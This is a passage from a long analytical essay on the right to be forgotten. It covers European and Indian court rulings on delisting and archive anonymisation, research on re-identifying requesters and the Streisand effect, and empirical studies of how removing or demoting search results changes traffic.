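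EU law prohibits the processing of data about matters such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Search engines index vast numbers of pages containing such data, and the Court thought it "scarcely conceivable" that an operator would ask everyone named on them for consent. A literal reading would have made a general search engine close to illegal. The Court therefore applied the prohibition to search engines only when a person asks for a delisting. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), the operator must then decide whether showing the link in results for the person's name is "strictly necessary" for other people's freedom of information. The operator may refuse the request if the person has manifestly made the data public, although the person can still object on grounds relating to their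 particular situation.

This stricter test probably changed few results for most sensitive data, because Google was already granting nearly all such requests. Results for crime reports were much less certain. For these, the Court listed the circumstances an operator must consider, including how serious the offence was, how the proceedings ended, how much time has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, and the consequences of publication for the person.

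The Court also created an outcome between delisting and refusal. If a page describes an earlier stage of a criminal case and the operator is entitled to keep the link, it must still arrange the results so that they give a correct overall picture of the current legal position. For example, a page reporting an acquittal must appear above the report of the arrest. Searchers lose no information, and the person is spared the worst misunderstanding. But this remedy works only if someone has published the acquittal, and newspapers often cover arrests more than acquittals.

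### Pages that are wrong

In *TU and RE v Google* (case C-460/20), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles criticising the group's investment model. They said the articles contained false claims. They also asked Google to remove thumbnails of themselves from image results. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), freedom of expression does not count against delisting if a significant part of the information proves inaccurate. The requester must prove the inaccuracy, but only with evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and need not first win a case against the publisher. The search engine operator need not investigate, but it must delist the link if the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious. Otherwise it can refuse,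 and the requester can go to a regulator or a court. Once the operator knows of such proceedings, it must warn users who find the link that somebody is disputing the page.

This division of work is sensible because the person in the article usually knows best which facts are wrong. But it depends on the evidence being genuine. A forged acquittal once fooled Google's reviewers, and a real acquittal is the kind of document that should settle a request.

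The Court treated the photographs separately. A preview in image results appears without the article around it, so the operator must judge how much the picture itself and any text displayed beside it inform the public. A search for a manager's name could therefore return the article in ordinary results but no photograph of him in image results.

### When the newspaper has to change the page

These limits apply to search engines, but a court can also act against the source. *Hurbain v. Belgium*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, concerned a doctor identified as G. in the judgment. In 1994, while driving under the influence of alcohol, he caused an accident that killed two people and injured three. The Brussels newspaper *Le Soir* named him in an article of about twenty lines. He received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In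 2008, *Le Soir* put its archive online for free, and the article became the first Google result for his name.

G. was afraid of losing patients or his job. In 2010 he asked the newspaper's owner to remove the article or take his name out of it. The company refused and asked Google to delist the page instead, but said it never got an answer. G. then sued the publisher, Patrick Hurbain. As a fallback he proposed a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave a page out of their results. In 2013 a Belgian court ordered Hurbain to replace the name with the letter X in the online version, and the appeal court in Liège upheld the order.

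Hurbain argued that Google's indexing caused the harm and that G. had sued the wrong party. The Liège judges answered that Google could find the article under G.'s name only because *Le Soir* kept it online with his name in it and without a tag to block indexing. The Court of Justice had already said in *Google Spain* that a person need not go to the publisher first. In *Hurbain* the Belgian courts added that the publisher can't simply send the person to the search engine.

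The Strasbourg court found, by 12 votes to 5, no violation of the publisher's freedom of expression (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium*). It stressed the need to preserve the integrity of press archives, but found that the article had no current or historical interest, that G. was not well known, and that leaving the article freely available was giving him a "virtual criminal record". The judgment allows national courts to make such orders in similar circumstances but does not oblige newspapers to search their archives for names.

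ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had represented sixteen interveners in the case, called this kind of interference with archives "akin to rewriting history" in its statement *European Court of Human Rights*. The objection is stronger against altering an archive than against delisting, because alteration changes the text that later readers see. But the Liège court reasonably answered that the paper edition still had the name, and that a reader interested in drunk driving lost nothing by not knowing who the driver was. That answer would be poor for an article about a minister, where the name would matter to readers.

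Anonymising an article does more than delisting it, because readers of the article no longer see the driver's name, whatever they searched for and whichever country they are in. Even so, people who made some effort could still find the name. *Le Soir* added a note offering the original version to anyone who sent an email. In late 2021, seven years after the newspaper first anonymised the article, the version with the full name was still accessible through *Le Soir*'s own search engine, although Google no longer returned it for a search on the name. The company anonymised it again in January 2022. An order against one newspaper also doesn't affect copies on other sites.

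### Court records in Delhi

On 29 May 2026 Justice Sachin Datta of the Delhi High Court applied the same ideas to court records in a ruling on more than 35 petitions. He held that the right to be forgotten is a constitutional right under Article 21, from which Indian courts derive the right to privacy. According to SCC Online's *Right to Be Forgotten Is a Facet of Article 21*, people who were acquitted or discharged, parties to matrimonial disputes and victims of sexual offences can have judicial records removed from name searches worldwide. The judge refused this to convicted people and public figures, and in cases of continuing public interest, so G., who was convicted, would apparently have had no claim.

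The order covered search engines such as Google and also Indian Kanoon, a free legal database that stores judgments and provides its own search. Srivastava reports in *Right to be forgotten* that the database had to disable name searches for the records in question but could still let users find them by case number, citation, court or date.

Indian Kanoon appealed in July. At a hearing in August, the appeal judges were sceptical of the restriction, remarking that no one knows case numbers (Thapliyal, 2026, *'No One Knows Case Numbers'*). They thought finding a judgment without searching by name might become a "herculean" task, but opposing counsel replied that the other companies had complied (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Disabling name-based court record searches may pose 'herculean' challenge*). The judges also observed that most lawyers cannot afford paid databases (Srivastava, *Most lawyers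 can't afford paid legal databases*). In September they asked whether a "blanket" restriction was necessary, when a court could consider each affected person's privacy individually (Thapliyal, 2026, *Right To Be Forgotten*).

The judges' concern is reasonable, because lawyers commonly know a case by the names of the parties. A European delisting leaves a historian many other ways to find a newspaper notice, but a lawyer who cannot search by name may lose the only search term she knows. The friction a name restriction adds therefore depends on how people normally look for the material, and in a legal database it affects professionals as well as the curious.

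On 30 September, with Indian Kanoon's appeal still undecided, the same court clarified that the de-indexing directions do not apply to Meta's platforms, such as Facebook. Meta had already taken down the URLs in the complaint, which removed the posts themselves and so went further than de-indexing would have. Srivastava reports that Meta did not object to the takedown but said it could not de-index anything because Facebook is not a search engine.

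The Delhi court has also declined to rule on other courts' records. A man living in Delhi wanted Google and Indian Kanoon to remove a 2019 bail order from searches for his name. The Gauhati High Court had granted him bail in a case in Assam, and a trial court later discharged him. On 20 November another Delhi judge rejected his petition for lack of jurisdiction. According to Jha's *Can't order takedown of other courts' orders from internet to protect privacy*, the judge reasoned that if online access from Delhi were enough to give her jurisdiction, every High Court could hear petitions about every other court's records. Delhi's judges can thus order Google to hide a record from users in New York, but this man has to file his request in Assam. In Europe, Google would at least have had to rank any page reporting his discharge above the bail order.

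### Names in AI answers

These rulings assume that a searcher gets a list of links or pictures. Someone who asks a chatbot about a person or reads an AI summary above the search results gets sentences instead. Information from a delisted page could get into those sentences in two ways.

The system may search the web and summarise what it finds. If it searches for the person's name through a service that applies delistings, the page should not come up. But it might search without the name. If a patient asks whether a certain doctor has ever been in trouble, the system could look for reports of doctors who caused fatal accidents, open the article and find the doctor's name in it. The patient would then learn about the accident even though the search engine had applied the delisting correctly.

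The information may also be in the model already, since delisting leaves the page online, where an AI developer can collect it as training data. In that case, there is no link to remove. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that researchers have no generic or efficient way to make a model forget selected training data. It also describes the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which trained its system on billions of untagged photographs and then could not identify all the pictures of a person who asked for erasure. Several regulators fined the company in 2022.

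A developer can instead block certain answers when a user enters a person's name. This is the closest equivalent to delisting, because the information stays in the model but a question containing the name no longer produces it.

The Court of Justice's reasoning would support such a duty. A paragraph about someone's life is closer than a page of links to the "detailed profile" that worried the judges in *Google Spain*. In *TU and RE* the Court required a separate assessment for photographs displayed outside their original context, and an AI summary also takes facts out of context. Both arguments are analogies from judgments about search results, but Article 17 of the GDPR applies to any controller, so a person can send an erasure request to an AI company. They would have to send a separate request to each company, just as they must ask Google and Bing separately for delisting.

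Some false chatbot answers have no source page. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. The model had made the story up, so delisting search results would not have solved the problem.

A name filter also needs a company to operate it. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model's weights on their own computer can leave the filter out, and the person who wants their name filtered then has no operator to send a request to.

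## Can delisted pages be found again, and does hiding them draw attention?

A delisting applied exactly as the law requires still leaves a gap that outsiders can detect: the page appears in a search for its title but disappears when the searcher adds one particular name. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) measured how much this reveals, using pages that Google had delisted. They submitted the paper in February 2016, a few weeks before Google began hiding delisted links according to the searcher's location, so some of their results describe a version of Google that Europeans no longer use. The gap remains because Google still delists by name only.

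### The newspapers' lists

Google doesn't publish the links it delists, but from July 2014 it told website owners which of their pages it had delisted. Search Engine Watch's *Google ‘Forgets’ Publisher Articles as EU Takedowns Begin* reports that James Ball of the *Guardian*, which had six articles on Google's list, called on media outlets to set up Twitter accounts that would tweet every delisted link. By December 2015, the BBC, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian* had republished 283 delisted links, 167 of them from the BBC. Xue and colleagues found it odd that only British media did this.

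The researchers downloaded and read all 283 articles, most of which dated from between 2000 and 2012. The main themes were violent crime, drink- and drug-driving, drug use, murder, prostitution, financial misconduct and sexual assault. These articles are not typical of delistings, since media sites accounted for only about 75,000 of the 1.5 million URLs in requests at the time, and most of the others concerned private details on social media and profile sites. The 283 pages are closer to the worst case for someone who wants to be forgotten, because a journalist had written about them and an editor had then republished the link.

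### What two searches give away

Exploiting the gap doesn't require access to Google's records. Articles in this sample named 2.1 people on average, so anyone who knows that Google has delisted an article has a short list of possible requesters. If a search for the title finds the article but a search for the title plus one of those names doesn't, that person very probably made the request. The researchers identified 80 requesters this way, who accounted for 103 of the articles. As a check, they searched for each missing link on google.com and always found it. They withheld the names and alerted Google.

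The comparison didn't identify the requester for the other 180 articles. Xue and colleagues think the text of these articles probably doesn't name the requester. They also tried names from the readers' comments, without success. The requester therefore stayed anonymous for nearly two thirds of the articles, even to people who knew which page Google had delisted.

Finding delistings without a published list is much harder. The researchers tried it with 85,123 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*. They narrowed these down to 4,164 candidates and ran 6,410 searches, each pairing an article with a name in it. They found two previously unreported delistings, about one per 3,200 searches. Google also limits how many automated searches it accepts from one place, but an attacker with some resources could get round that.

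Xue and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that such an attacker could uncover 30 to 40% of the delisted media links in the EU. The figure comes from the British sample (103 of 283, or 36%) and assumes that the attacker checks every article in the European press. The *El Mundo* test can't confirm it, because nobody outside Google knows how many of the 4,164 articles Google had delisted. The method would work far less well on social media, because the about 13,000 Facebook links that Google had delisted were scattered among the pages of 1.65 billion users.

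Worldwide delisting would not stop people from finding delisted pages this way, since the comparison works within a single version of Google. Google could largely prevent it by dropping the article from every search, including searches for its title. But if an article reports that police arrested two people for sexual assault, and a court acquits one of them, that person's request would also hide the report about the other. Xue and colleagues saw no other effective defence, and accepted that many people would regard dropping articles from every search as a strong form of censorship.

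### How much effort a searcher needs

The researchers also searched google.com for each of the 80 names alone, to see how far down the delisted link appeared. It was among the first ten results for 37 names and among the first 20 for 44 of the 80. For another ten names it was between 21st and 200th, and for the remaining 26 it was not in the first 200.

These figures still give a rough picture of what a name search would show if nobody had delisted anything. For about half of these people, delisting hid something that a person looking them up could easily have come across. For about a third, it hid something that hardly anyone would have scrolled down to, perhaps because many other people share the name. (The British version of Google may have ranked British news pages higher, in which case that third is an overestimate.)

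When the researchers added the article's title to the name, all 26 of the deeply buried links came up in the first ten results. How hard it is to find a delisted page therefore depends mostly on what the searcher already knows. An employer who types in an applicant's name has no reason to search further, because they don't know there is anything to find. A former colleague who remembers the headline needs one search. Somebody who wants to expose delistings in bulk may need thousands of searches for each delisting. This suggests that similar measures would work poorly against escaped model weights, since a person who wants a leaked model usually knows its name.

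Google took some care not to reveal to the employer that a result had been delisted. It warns people who search for a name that some results may have been removed under European data protection law. In 2014, users noticed this warning even on searches for friends who had never filed a request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice* (2014). A warning shown only for affected names would have exposed everyone whose request had succeeded.

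### Did the requesters become better known?

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide information draws more attention to it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Xue and colleagues looked for the effect among their 80 requesters, starting from the day a publisher republished each link.

They measured each person's visibility by the relative number of worldwide Google searches for the name, taken from Google Trends, and by the number of tweets containing the exact full name. They averaged each measure over roughly two months before republication (M_b) and two months after (M_a). The "gain" is M_a/M_b if visibility rose and −M_b/M_a if it fell. A gain of 4 means the person became four times as visible, and a gain of −3 means visibility dropped to a third.

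| | Google Trends | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Names with data, out of 80 | 22 | 44 |
| Visibility rose | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, rose from zero | 3 | 10 |
| Visibility fell | 12 | 24 |
| Of these, fell to zero | 4 | 6 |
| Average gain where visibility rose | 1.69 | 9.31 |
| Average gain where visibility fell | −1.35 | −2.34 |
| Largest rise | 3.08 | 31.48 |
| Largest fall | −2.76 | −6.18 |

On each measure, slightly fewer than half the names rose, about what chance would produce. The rises were larger than the falls, especially on Twitter, so a few people may have suffered a real Streisand effect. But half of the Twitter rises started from zero, where a single tweet counts as an infinite increase. Two requesters had almost no visibility before republication and clear peaks afterwards, though the researchers accept that random noise could explain even these.

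Google Trends had no data on 58 of the 80 names, and the researchers found no tweets for more than 30. Most of these people were obscure, and the right to be forgotten matters most to people like them. The missing data suggest that republishing the links did not start a large wave of searches for them. But Google Trends doesn't register small numbers of searches, and twenty extra searches by neighbours and colleagues could do someone a good deal of harm. The study also had no comparison group of similar people whose links nobody had republished. The publishers listed links rather than requesters, and Xue and colleagues thought the effect might have been much stronger if the publishers had printed the names.

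Even so, most of these people did not visibly become better known, although a national newspaper or broadcaster had publicised their delistings. Such publicity was rare. If Google delisted 34.5% of the 75,000 media URLs, the rate Bertram and colleagues later reported for news pages, it delisted about 26,000, and the British lists covered roughly 1% of those.

### The shoplifter and the lawyer

In July 2014 the *Oxford Mail*, a local newspaper, reported that someone had asked Google to remove links to its article about a man's shoplifting conviction. The article had 28 views before then. Within the month it had more than 13,000, and the story about the removal had another 10,000, the paper's assistant editor told the trade site Journalism.co.uk for *Publishers rebel against Google's hidden results*.

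This large surge doesn't contradict the study, which measured interest in a person's name, not visits to an article. Most of the 13,000 readers had presumably never met the man and were curious about a new legal procedure. The *Oxford Mail* was also one of the first British news sites to receive a notice, and it was unlikely to get the same response to its fiftieth. The surge would still have been bad for the shoplifter if even a few of the new readers knew him.

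Costeja González's lawsuit drew attention to the debt he wanted people to forget. The case reached the EU's highest court under his own name, and Xue and colleagues observed that his name now appears on thousands of websites, generally next to an account of the debt. The courts have since reduced that risk by withholding claimants' names. The claimants in the later judgments appear as GC, or as TU and RE, and the Belgian doctor is known only as G.

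In the Oxford and Luxembourg cases, people with an audience learned about the attempt to hide something and found the attempt more interesting than the thing itself. Hardly anybody had wanted to read about the shoplifting, and a 1998 auction of a stranger's property would not have made international news. Most requesters never attract that sort of attention, because searchers see an ordinary page of results and meet no barrier. When a government suddenly blocks a website, by contrast, its users may learn how to get round censorship. The danger comes mainly from people who find out about a delisting, and for nearly a decade Google itself told the publishers.

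### Google's notices to publishers

Google sent its notices through Webmaster Tools, its service for website operators. Each notice listed the affected URLs but withheld the name in the search. Google warned that the name often wasn't that of anyone prominent on the page and might appear only in a comment, so a publisher who guessed could expose the wrong person. In September 2015 Google added a form for publishers to ask it to reconsider. Erdos (2017), in *Communicating Responsibilities*, pointed out that the form made sense only if publishers could work out whose request it was, yet Google maintained that the notices contained no personal data.

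Cleland Thom, a media trainer, advised editors to use the information to write a new story that repeated the link, which would put another result on Google. He also warned that they might repeat a libel, or report a conviction that had since been overturned on appeal. The requester would have to notice the new page and file another request to have it delisted.

In November 2014 European regulators declared that routine notices to publishers had no legal basis (Article 29 Working Party, 2014). Spain's regulator, the AEPD, fined Google €150,000 in September 2016 after three people complained. The AEPD cited publishers who had reposted a page at a new address, published lists of delisted links, or written a news story about the delisting. Erdos supported the decision, but thought the AEPD had too quickly dismissed publishers' interest in challenging unfair delistings, which rests on their freedom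 to impart information. He suggested that before notifying a publisher, a search engine should get it to sign a contract not to disclose anything that would identify the requester.

Google replied, reasonably, that the regulators accepted it might contact a publisher before deciding a difficult request, and asked why the same disclosure should become illegal after the decision. It also told the court that it had sent 42,808 notices and knew of no website owner who had used one maliciously against a requester. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in Oxford, unless an editor who acts on principle doesn't count as malicious.

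In April 2019 the Audiencia Nacional (2019) annulled the fine, mainly on the procedural ground that the authority had used a penalty case to lay down a general rule without making findings about the three complaints. The judges had doubts about the authority's reading of the GDPR, but they did not rule that the notices were lawful. They also noted that a notice can sometimes help the person concerned, who usually wants the page itself removed. For example, a website that had published a court judgment naming a victim of gender violence might remove the name after Google notified it.

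### The Swedish case

In March 2020 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for failing to remove two results properly and partly for notifying websites about delistings, which it ordered Google to stop doing. The full decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020), published under the agency's former name, Datainspektionen, describes a newspaper article about criminal allegations against one complainant. After Google blocked the link, the same article reappeared on the same site at a new address, and the complainant had to apply again. The regulator did not show that a notice had prompted the reposting. It also objected that Google's request form warned applicants that Google might inform the website, which could discourage them from applying.

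Google appealed. Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* that the Stockholm Administrative Court could not understand how the notices could guard against fraudulent requests, since Google sent them only after removing the link. This is a weak argument, because Google can restore a link, and had done so after hearing from publishers. The regulator argued more convincingly that a publisher doesn't know what the requester told Google, so it is badly placed to judge whether the decision was wrong. The notices also exposed every successful requester with a page on a participating site, to catch what was probably a small number of mistakes.

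The Stockholm court lowered the total to 52 million kronor in November 2020, and a year later an appeal court in Gothenburg cut it to 50 million, all of it for the notices. The Supreme Administrative Court then refused to hear the case. Digital Policy Alert dates the refusal to 20 December 2022, while Google has said that the decision took effect in December 2023.

In May 2022 Spain's AEPD (2022) fined Google €10 million, partly for passing removal requests to the Lumen Project, which keeps a public database of them in the United States. Google had sent Lumen the requesters' identities, email addresses and stated reasons, along with the URLs.

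### Notices without addresses

The Swedish order covered only searches made from Sweden, but Google changed its notices everywhere. By February 2024 the notices no longer listed the affected URLs, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024).

A publisher's right to ask for a second review is now much less useful. An editor who learns only that Google has delisted a page from an archive of several hundred thousand articles can't explain why the decision was wrong. The newspaper could look for the page by comparing searches, but the *El Mundo* test suggests that this would take thousands of attempts. Google could consult publishers before it decides hard cases, under a contract like the one Erdos proposed. This would keep some of the check on mistakes without announcing every delisting, but it would slow those decisions.

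Xue and colleagues urged Google in 2016 to stop notifying publishers. Requesters are safer now that the notices don't identify pages, but the 283 links in their study came from notices that did, so nobody could collect a sample the same way today.

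## Does removing or lowering a search result reduce use of what it points to?

More than twelve years after *Google Spain*, no published study appears to have counted visits to pages before and after Google delisted them. Bertram and colleagues counted requests and decisions, Xue and colleagues tracked interest in people's names, and Lloyd and Umbach asked about attitudes. The *Oxford Mail* released view counts, but only for one article, which it had publicised itself. A project called *The Right to be Forgotten* had trouble collecting even lists of delisted articles from European media. Some outlets did not know that Google had notified them, and others had kept no record or would not share their figures.

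### The study that would settle it

Web servers log every visit, so the data needed to measure the effect of delisting exist. A researcher could match pages that Google delisted with similar pages for which it refused a request, and compare how visits to each group changed after the decision. If visits to the delisted pages fell by half while visits to the others fell by 10%, delisting would have cut visits by about 44% (1 − 0.5/0.9).

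Pages whose delisting requests were refused are a useful comparison because interest in old news fades anyway, and because whatever prompted a request, such as a new job or a quarrel, may also have led people to look at the page. But Google tends to refuse requests when the public still has an interest in a page, and those pages probably keep their readers longer. The best comparison would therefore use borderline cases, such as two reports of old convictions that reviewers decided differently, and would check that visits to both had followed the same trend before the decisions. It would also need thousands of pages, since many get almost no visits, like the Oxford shoplifting article before its publicity.

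Publishers can't measure this alone, because they have the logs but Google no longer tells them which pages it has delisted. Google could measure most of it, because it knows how often people clicked a link in results for a name before the delisting, and how many clicks the page gets from other searches afterwards. It could publish averages over thousands of pages without identifying anyone.

### A simple model

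Without that study, it helps to separate two quantities. Suppose a share *s* of a page's readers arrive by searching for the person's name, and a share *r* of those find another route once the link has gone. Use of the page then falls by

*s*(1 − *r*).

As an illustration, if *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.25, readership falls by 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, or 45%. Of every 100 readers, 60 used to reach the page by searching for the name. Of those 60, 15 still get there another way and 45 never see it.

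The fall in use can't be larger than *s*, however hard the other routes are. For requesters whose links already appeared far down the results, *s* was probably close to zero. The model also counts all readers equally, although a requester usually cares most about those who search by name.

For the requester, *r* should include people who find the same information on a different page. If six websites carry a story and Google delists one, that page may lose most of its readers, but just as many people as before may learn the story because they can read it on the other five.

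### The film experiment

The closest causal evidence comes from film piracy. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, built their own search engine so they could change what people saw. Participants from a survey panel picked a film they wanted to watch from a list of 50, then used the search engine to find a copy online. Each received a $20 prepaid card and could keep the film and any money left over, so pirating the film saved them about $10.

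The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the search results. The control version showed the first 100 results from a major search engine, unchanged. The second put legal offers in the top three places on each of the ten pages and replaced every pirate link on the first page with a legal one. The third did the same in favor of pirate links. In this general sample, 196 people completed the task and questionnaire.

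A second experiment had 234 participants aged 18 to 25 with some college education, a group that pirates more. It added milder versions that changed only the top three results on the first page. The table shows the share of people who got their film legally. The last two columns cover only those whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy, because it included a word such as "download" or the name of a pirate site.

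| Search results | General sample | College-age sample | General, pirate search first | College-age, pirate search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal links promoted | 94.4% | 91.7% | 15 of 17 | 10 of 14 |
| Legal links promoted, mild | – | 75.5% | – | 4 of 14 |
| Unchanged | 80.0% | 61.9% | 4 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Pirate links promoted, mild | – | 47.7% | – | 7 of 15 |
| Pirate links promoted | 56.9% | 39.2% | 5 of 11 | 2 of 9 |

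Promoting legal links cut piracy in the general sample from 20% to 5.6%, a fall of 72%. In the college-age sample, piracy fell by 78%. The milder change cut it by 36% in that sample, though the evidence for this effect is statistically weak. These effects are large given that pirate links were still available further down the results. Most people who would otherwise have pirated a film paid for it instead of looking on the second page.

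Among people in the general sample who began with a pirate search, 4 of 12 bought legally when the results were unchanged, and 15 of 17 did when legal links came first. This result is the most striking because critics of search demotion had argued that such people would pirate no matter what the search engine displayed. Those who saw legal links first did not give up at once, and ran about four searches each, compared with two and a half among those who saw unchanged results.

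But these groups are tiny, and chance must play a large part in the figures. Among college-age participants who began with a pirate search, 7 of 15 bought legally when pirate links were mildly promoted, but nobody did when results were unchanged. Making piracy easier is very unlikely to have caused more legal purchases. Typing "download" is also weak evidence that someone is determined to pirate. When Sivan and colleagues looked at people who had pirated at least two films in the past year, 10 of 12 bought legally with legal links promoted and 5 of 8 with unchanged results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

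The main comparison is sounder but also has limits. Only 235 of the 632 people who logged in and saw the task finished it, though completion rates were similar in each group. The researchers relied on participants to say where they got the film, and some may have hidden piracy. The researchers could not tell whether people switched because pirate links took more effort to find, looked less trustworthy or seemed less socially acceptable. Each person looked for one film, so the experiment doesn't show whether regular users would learn to skip the search engine and go straight to a pirate site. The research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which had no say in the study.

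In the Technology Policy Institute's *Using Search Results to Fight Piracy*, Smith cited delisting under the right to be forgotten as a precedent for acting against pirate links. His findings are harder to apply to delisting, because his experiment both pushed pirate links down and put legal copies of the same film in their place. It therefore can't show how many people would have kept searching if nothing had replaced the pirate links.

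### When stories left Google News

Evidence from news aggregators comes closer to a test of removal without a replacement. Google News collects headlines and excerpts from thousands of publishers and links to the full articles. For about seven weeks from 23 December 2009, during contract negotiations with the Associated Press (AP), a large American news agency, Google stopped adding its stories. Yahoo! News continued to carry AP stories throughout.

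In *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) compared where Google News and Yahoo! News users went next. After the AP stories disappeared from Google News, the odds that its users would go on to an American news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28%, relative to Yahoo! News users. The AP summaries had apparently been leading people to fuller coverage in newspapers. Visits to Google News did not fall, so there was no sign that readers were leaving to find the missing stories elsewhere.

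The odds rose by 96% between January and October 2010, by which time a long-term agreement had restored the stories. This supports the first result, but a rise of 39% would have been enough to reverse the fall, so other things probably changed in those nine months too.

Chiou and Tucker warn that seven weeks may have been too short for users to notice the change and switch to another aggregator. This is a weakness in a study of competition between aggregators, but it makes the case more like delisting, because a person who searches for a name is not supposed to notice that a result is missing.

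The Spanish case was larger. A new copyright law required aggregators to pay publishers for links with excerpts, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google closed its Spanish news service on 16 December 2014. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) studied the browsing records of Microsoft users in Spain who had agreed to share their data. They matched 2,317 Google News users with the same number of non-users who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure, when both groups had the same tools. Any difference in what the two groups had read before the closure could then be attributed to Google News, provided that using it had left no lasting habits.

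They estimate that the closure cut these users' news reading by about 20%, and their visits to publishers' pages by about 10%. Google News had accounted for 24% of their reading, so the study gives rough values for both parts of the model. With *s* at 24% and a fall of 18 to 20%, depending on how one converts the estimate, *r* was between a sixth and a quarter. The 24% seems to include views of Google News's own front page, which no longer existed, so readers probably replaced a larger share of the publishers' pages. They replaced those pages with other news, not necessarily with the articles they would have found through Google News.

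Spain's 20 largest publishers lost no measurable traffic overall from these users when Google News shut down. Smaller publishers had been getting about 26% more traffic from them while it was running. Readers already knew the big newspapers and could go to them directly, but they had often depended on the aggregator to find the small ones. They also had more trouble replacing some kinds of news, especially breaking news and subjects their favourite newspapers covered poorly.

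In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2016) used visit counts for 109 newspapers in Spain, Germany and France and estimated the loss to Spanish outlets at 11%. The published version gives a range of 8% to 14%, relative to outlets in France and Italy, according to INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers* (2020). The two research teams used different data and comparison groups, so their agreement on the size of the loss is reassuring.

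The two studies found different effects on the other routes. Athey and colleagues found that readers partly made up for the closure by going directly to newspapers and by searching. In Calzada and Gil's draft, direct visits fell by 14% and visits from search by 12%. Calzada and Gil suggest that people also discover newspapers through an aggregator and later visit them on their own. If so, removing one route can weaken the others, and *r* may be smaller than it first looks.

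The German case tests lower visibility, since the links stayed. In October 2014 the publisher Axel Springer refused to let Google use its excerpts for free, and for about two weeks Google showed only shortened versions. The published estimate is that visits to its outlets fell by 8%. Other German publishers that refused had no significant loss, so the effect of shortening excerpts is less certain than the effect of closing the whole service.

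### How many people find another route?

Experience with paid search links suggests that *r* varies widely. In February 2010, under pressure from the US Department of Justice, Google agreed to ban online pharmacies from its paid results unless an American association of pharmacy regulators had certified them. The banned sites could still appear in ordinary results, so determined customers could find them by scrolling down. *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014) used click data from 2008 to 2012 to measure how many did.

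Pharmacies certified by some other body, many of them Canadian, had received an average of 6,531 paid clicks and 1,823 ordinary clicks a month before the ban. Afterwards, paid clicks fell to almost nothing, but ordinary clicks rose by an average of 5,779 a month compared with similar health websites. A few big pharmacies accounted for much of that rise. At the median site, the gain in ordinary clicks equalled 44% of all its previous clicks. About two thirds of these sites' clicks had come from advertising, and dividing 44% by that share gives an *r* of very roughly two thirds.

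Pharmacies with no certificate gained almost no ordinary clicks. Their lower ranking might have been part of the reason, but the difference persisted when Chesnes and colleagues compared sites that had received similar numbers of ordinary clicks before the ban. They think customers had become more worried about safety. Monthly searches for the pharmacy regulators' association and its certification scheme roughly quadrupled, and in an earlier audit eight drug samples from uncertified sites had failed authenticity tests, while none from certified sites had. The ban therefore warned people about the product as well as adding effort, and the customers who kept looking for a pharmacy were those with the most reason to trust it.

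Companies that stopped buying ads on searches for their own names also got mixed results. *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* reports that when eBay did this, most of the traffic still reached its site. When Edmunds.com, a car-buying site, ran a similar experiment, it lost more than half of the traffic that had come through those ads. The difference is surprising, because in both cases people had typed the company's name and could still have used an unpaid link. Even a small obstacle can therefore divert many people who seem to know which site they want, though it doesn't always.

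### Google's own figures

Google has published larger numbers, but not the data behind them. It lowers the ranking of websites that attract many valid copyright complaints. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Strengthens The Pirate (DMCA) Penalty Algorithm* (2022), Google told the US Copyright Office that an affected site loses an average of 89% of its traffic from Google Search. IBTimes UK's *Google: Downranking online piracy sites in search results* gave the same percentage from data that Google had analysed in May 2016, so Google may have repeated the older figure.

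Even if accurate, the 89% figure measures only the drop in visits from one search engine, so piracy as a whole must have fallen by less. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers file sharing, reports in *Google Downranks 65,000 Pirate Sites in Search Results* that pirate sites moved to new domains to escape the penalty, and that smaller sites picked up searches that used to lead to the big ones. A count of visits to the demoted addresses would miss this displacement.

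Google has taken a similar approach to fake sexual images of real people, the closest of these cases to a search for a person's name. Google said in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that ranking changes had reduced exposure to explicit image results by over 70% on searches that sought such images and included a name. Where possible, it aimed to show news articles and other non-explicit results instead. The 70% figure measures what appeared on the results page, and Google did not say how many people found the images elsewhere.

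The effect on a website depends on how much of its traffic comes from search. MrDeepFakes, a site that distributed such images, got 60% of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. If a site like that lost 89% of its search visits, as Google says demoted pirate sites do, and nobody found another way in, its total traffic would fall by 53%. If a quarter of the lost visits returned by another route (*r* = 0.25), the fall would be 40%. Both figures combine data from different kinds of site, so they only illustrate the scale.

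### What carries over to a search for a name?

An employer who looks up a job applicant doesn't know that a delisted article exists, so she doesn't need a substitute for it. The film participants did need one, because they had chosen a film and would have noticed if no copy of it appeared.

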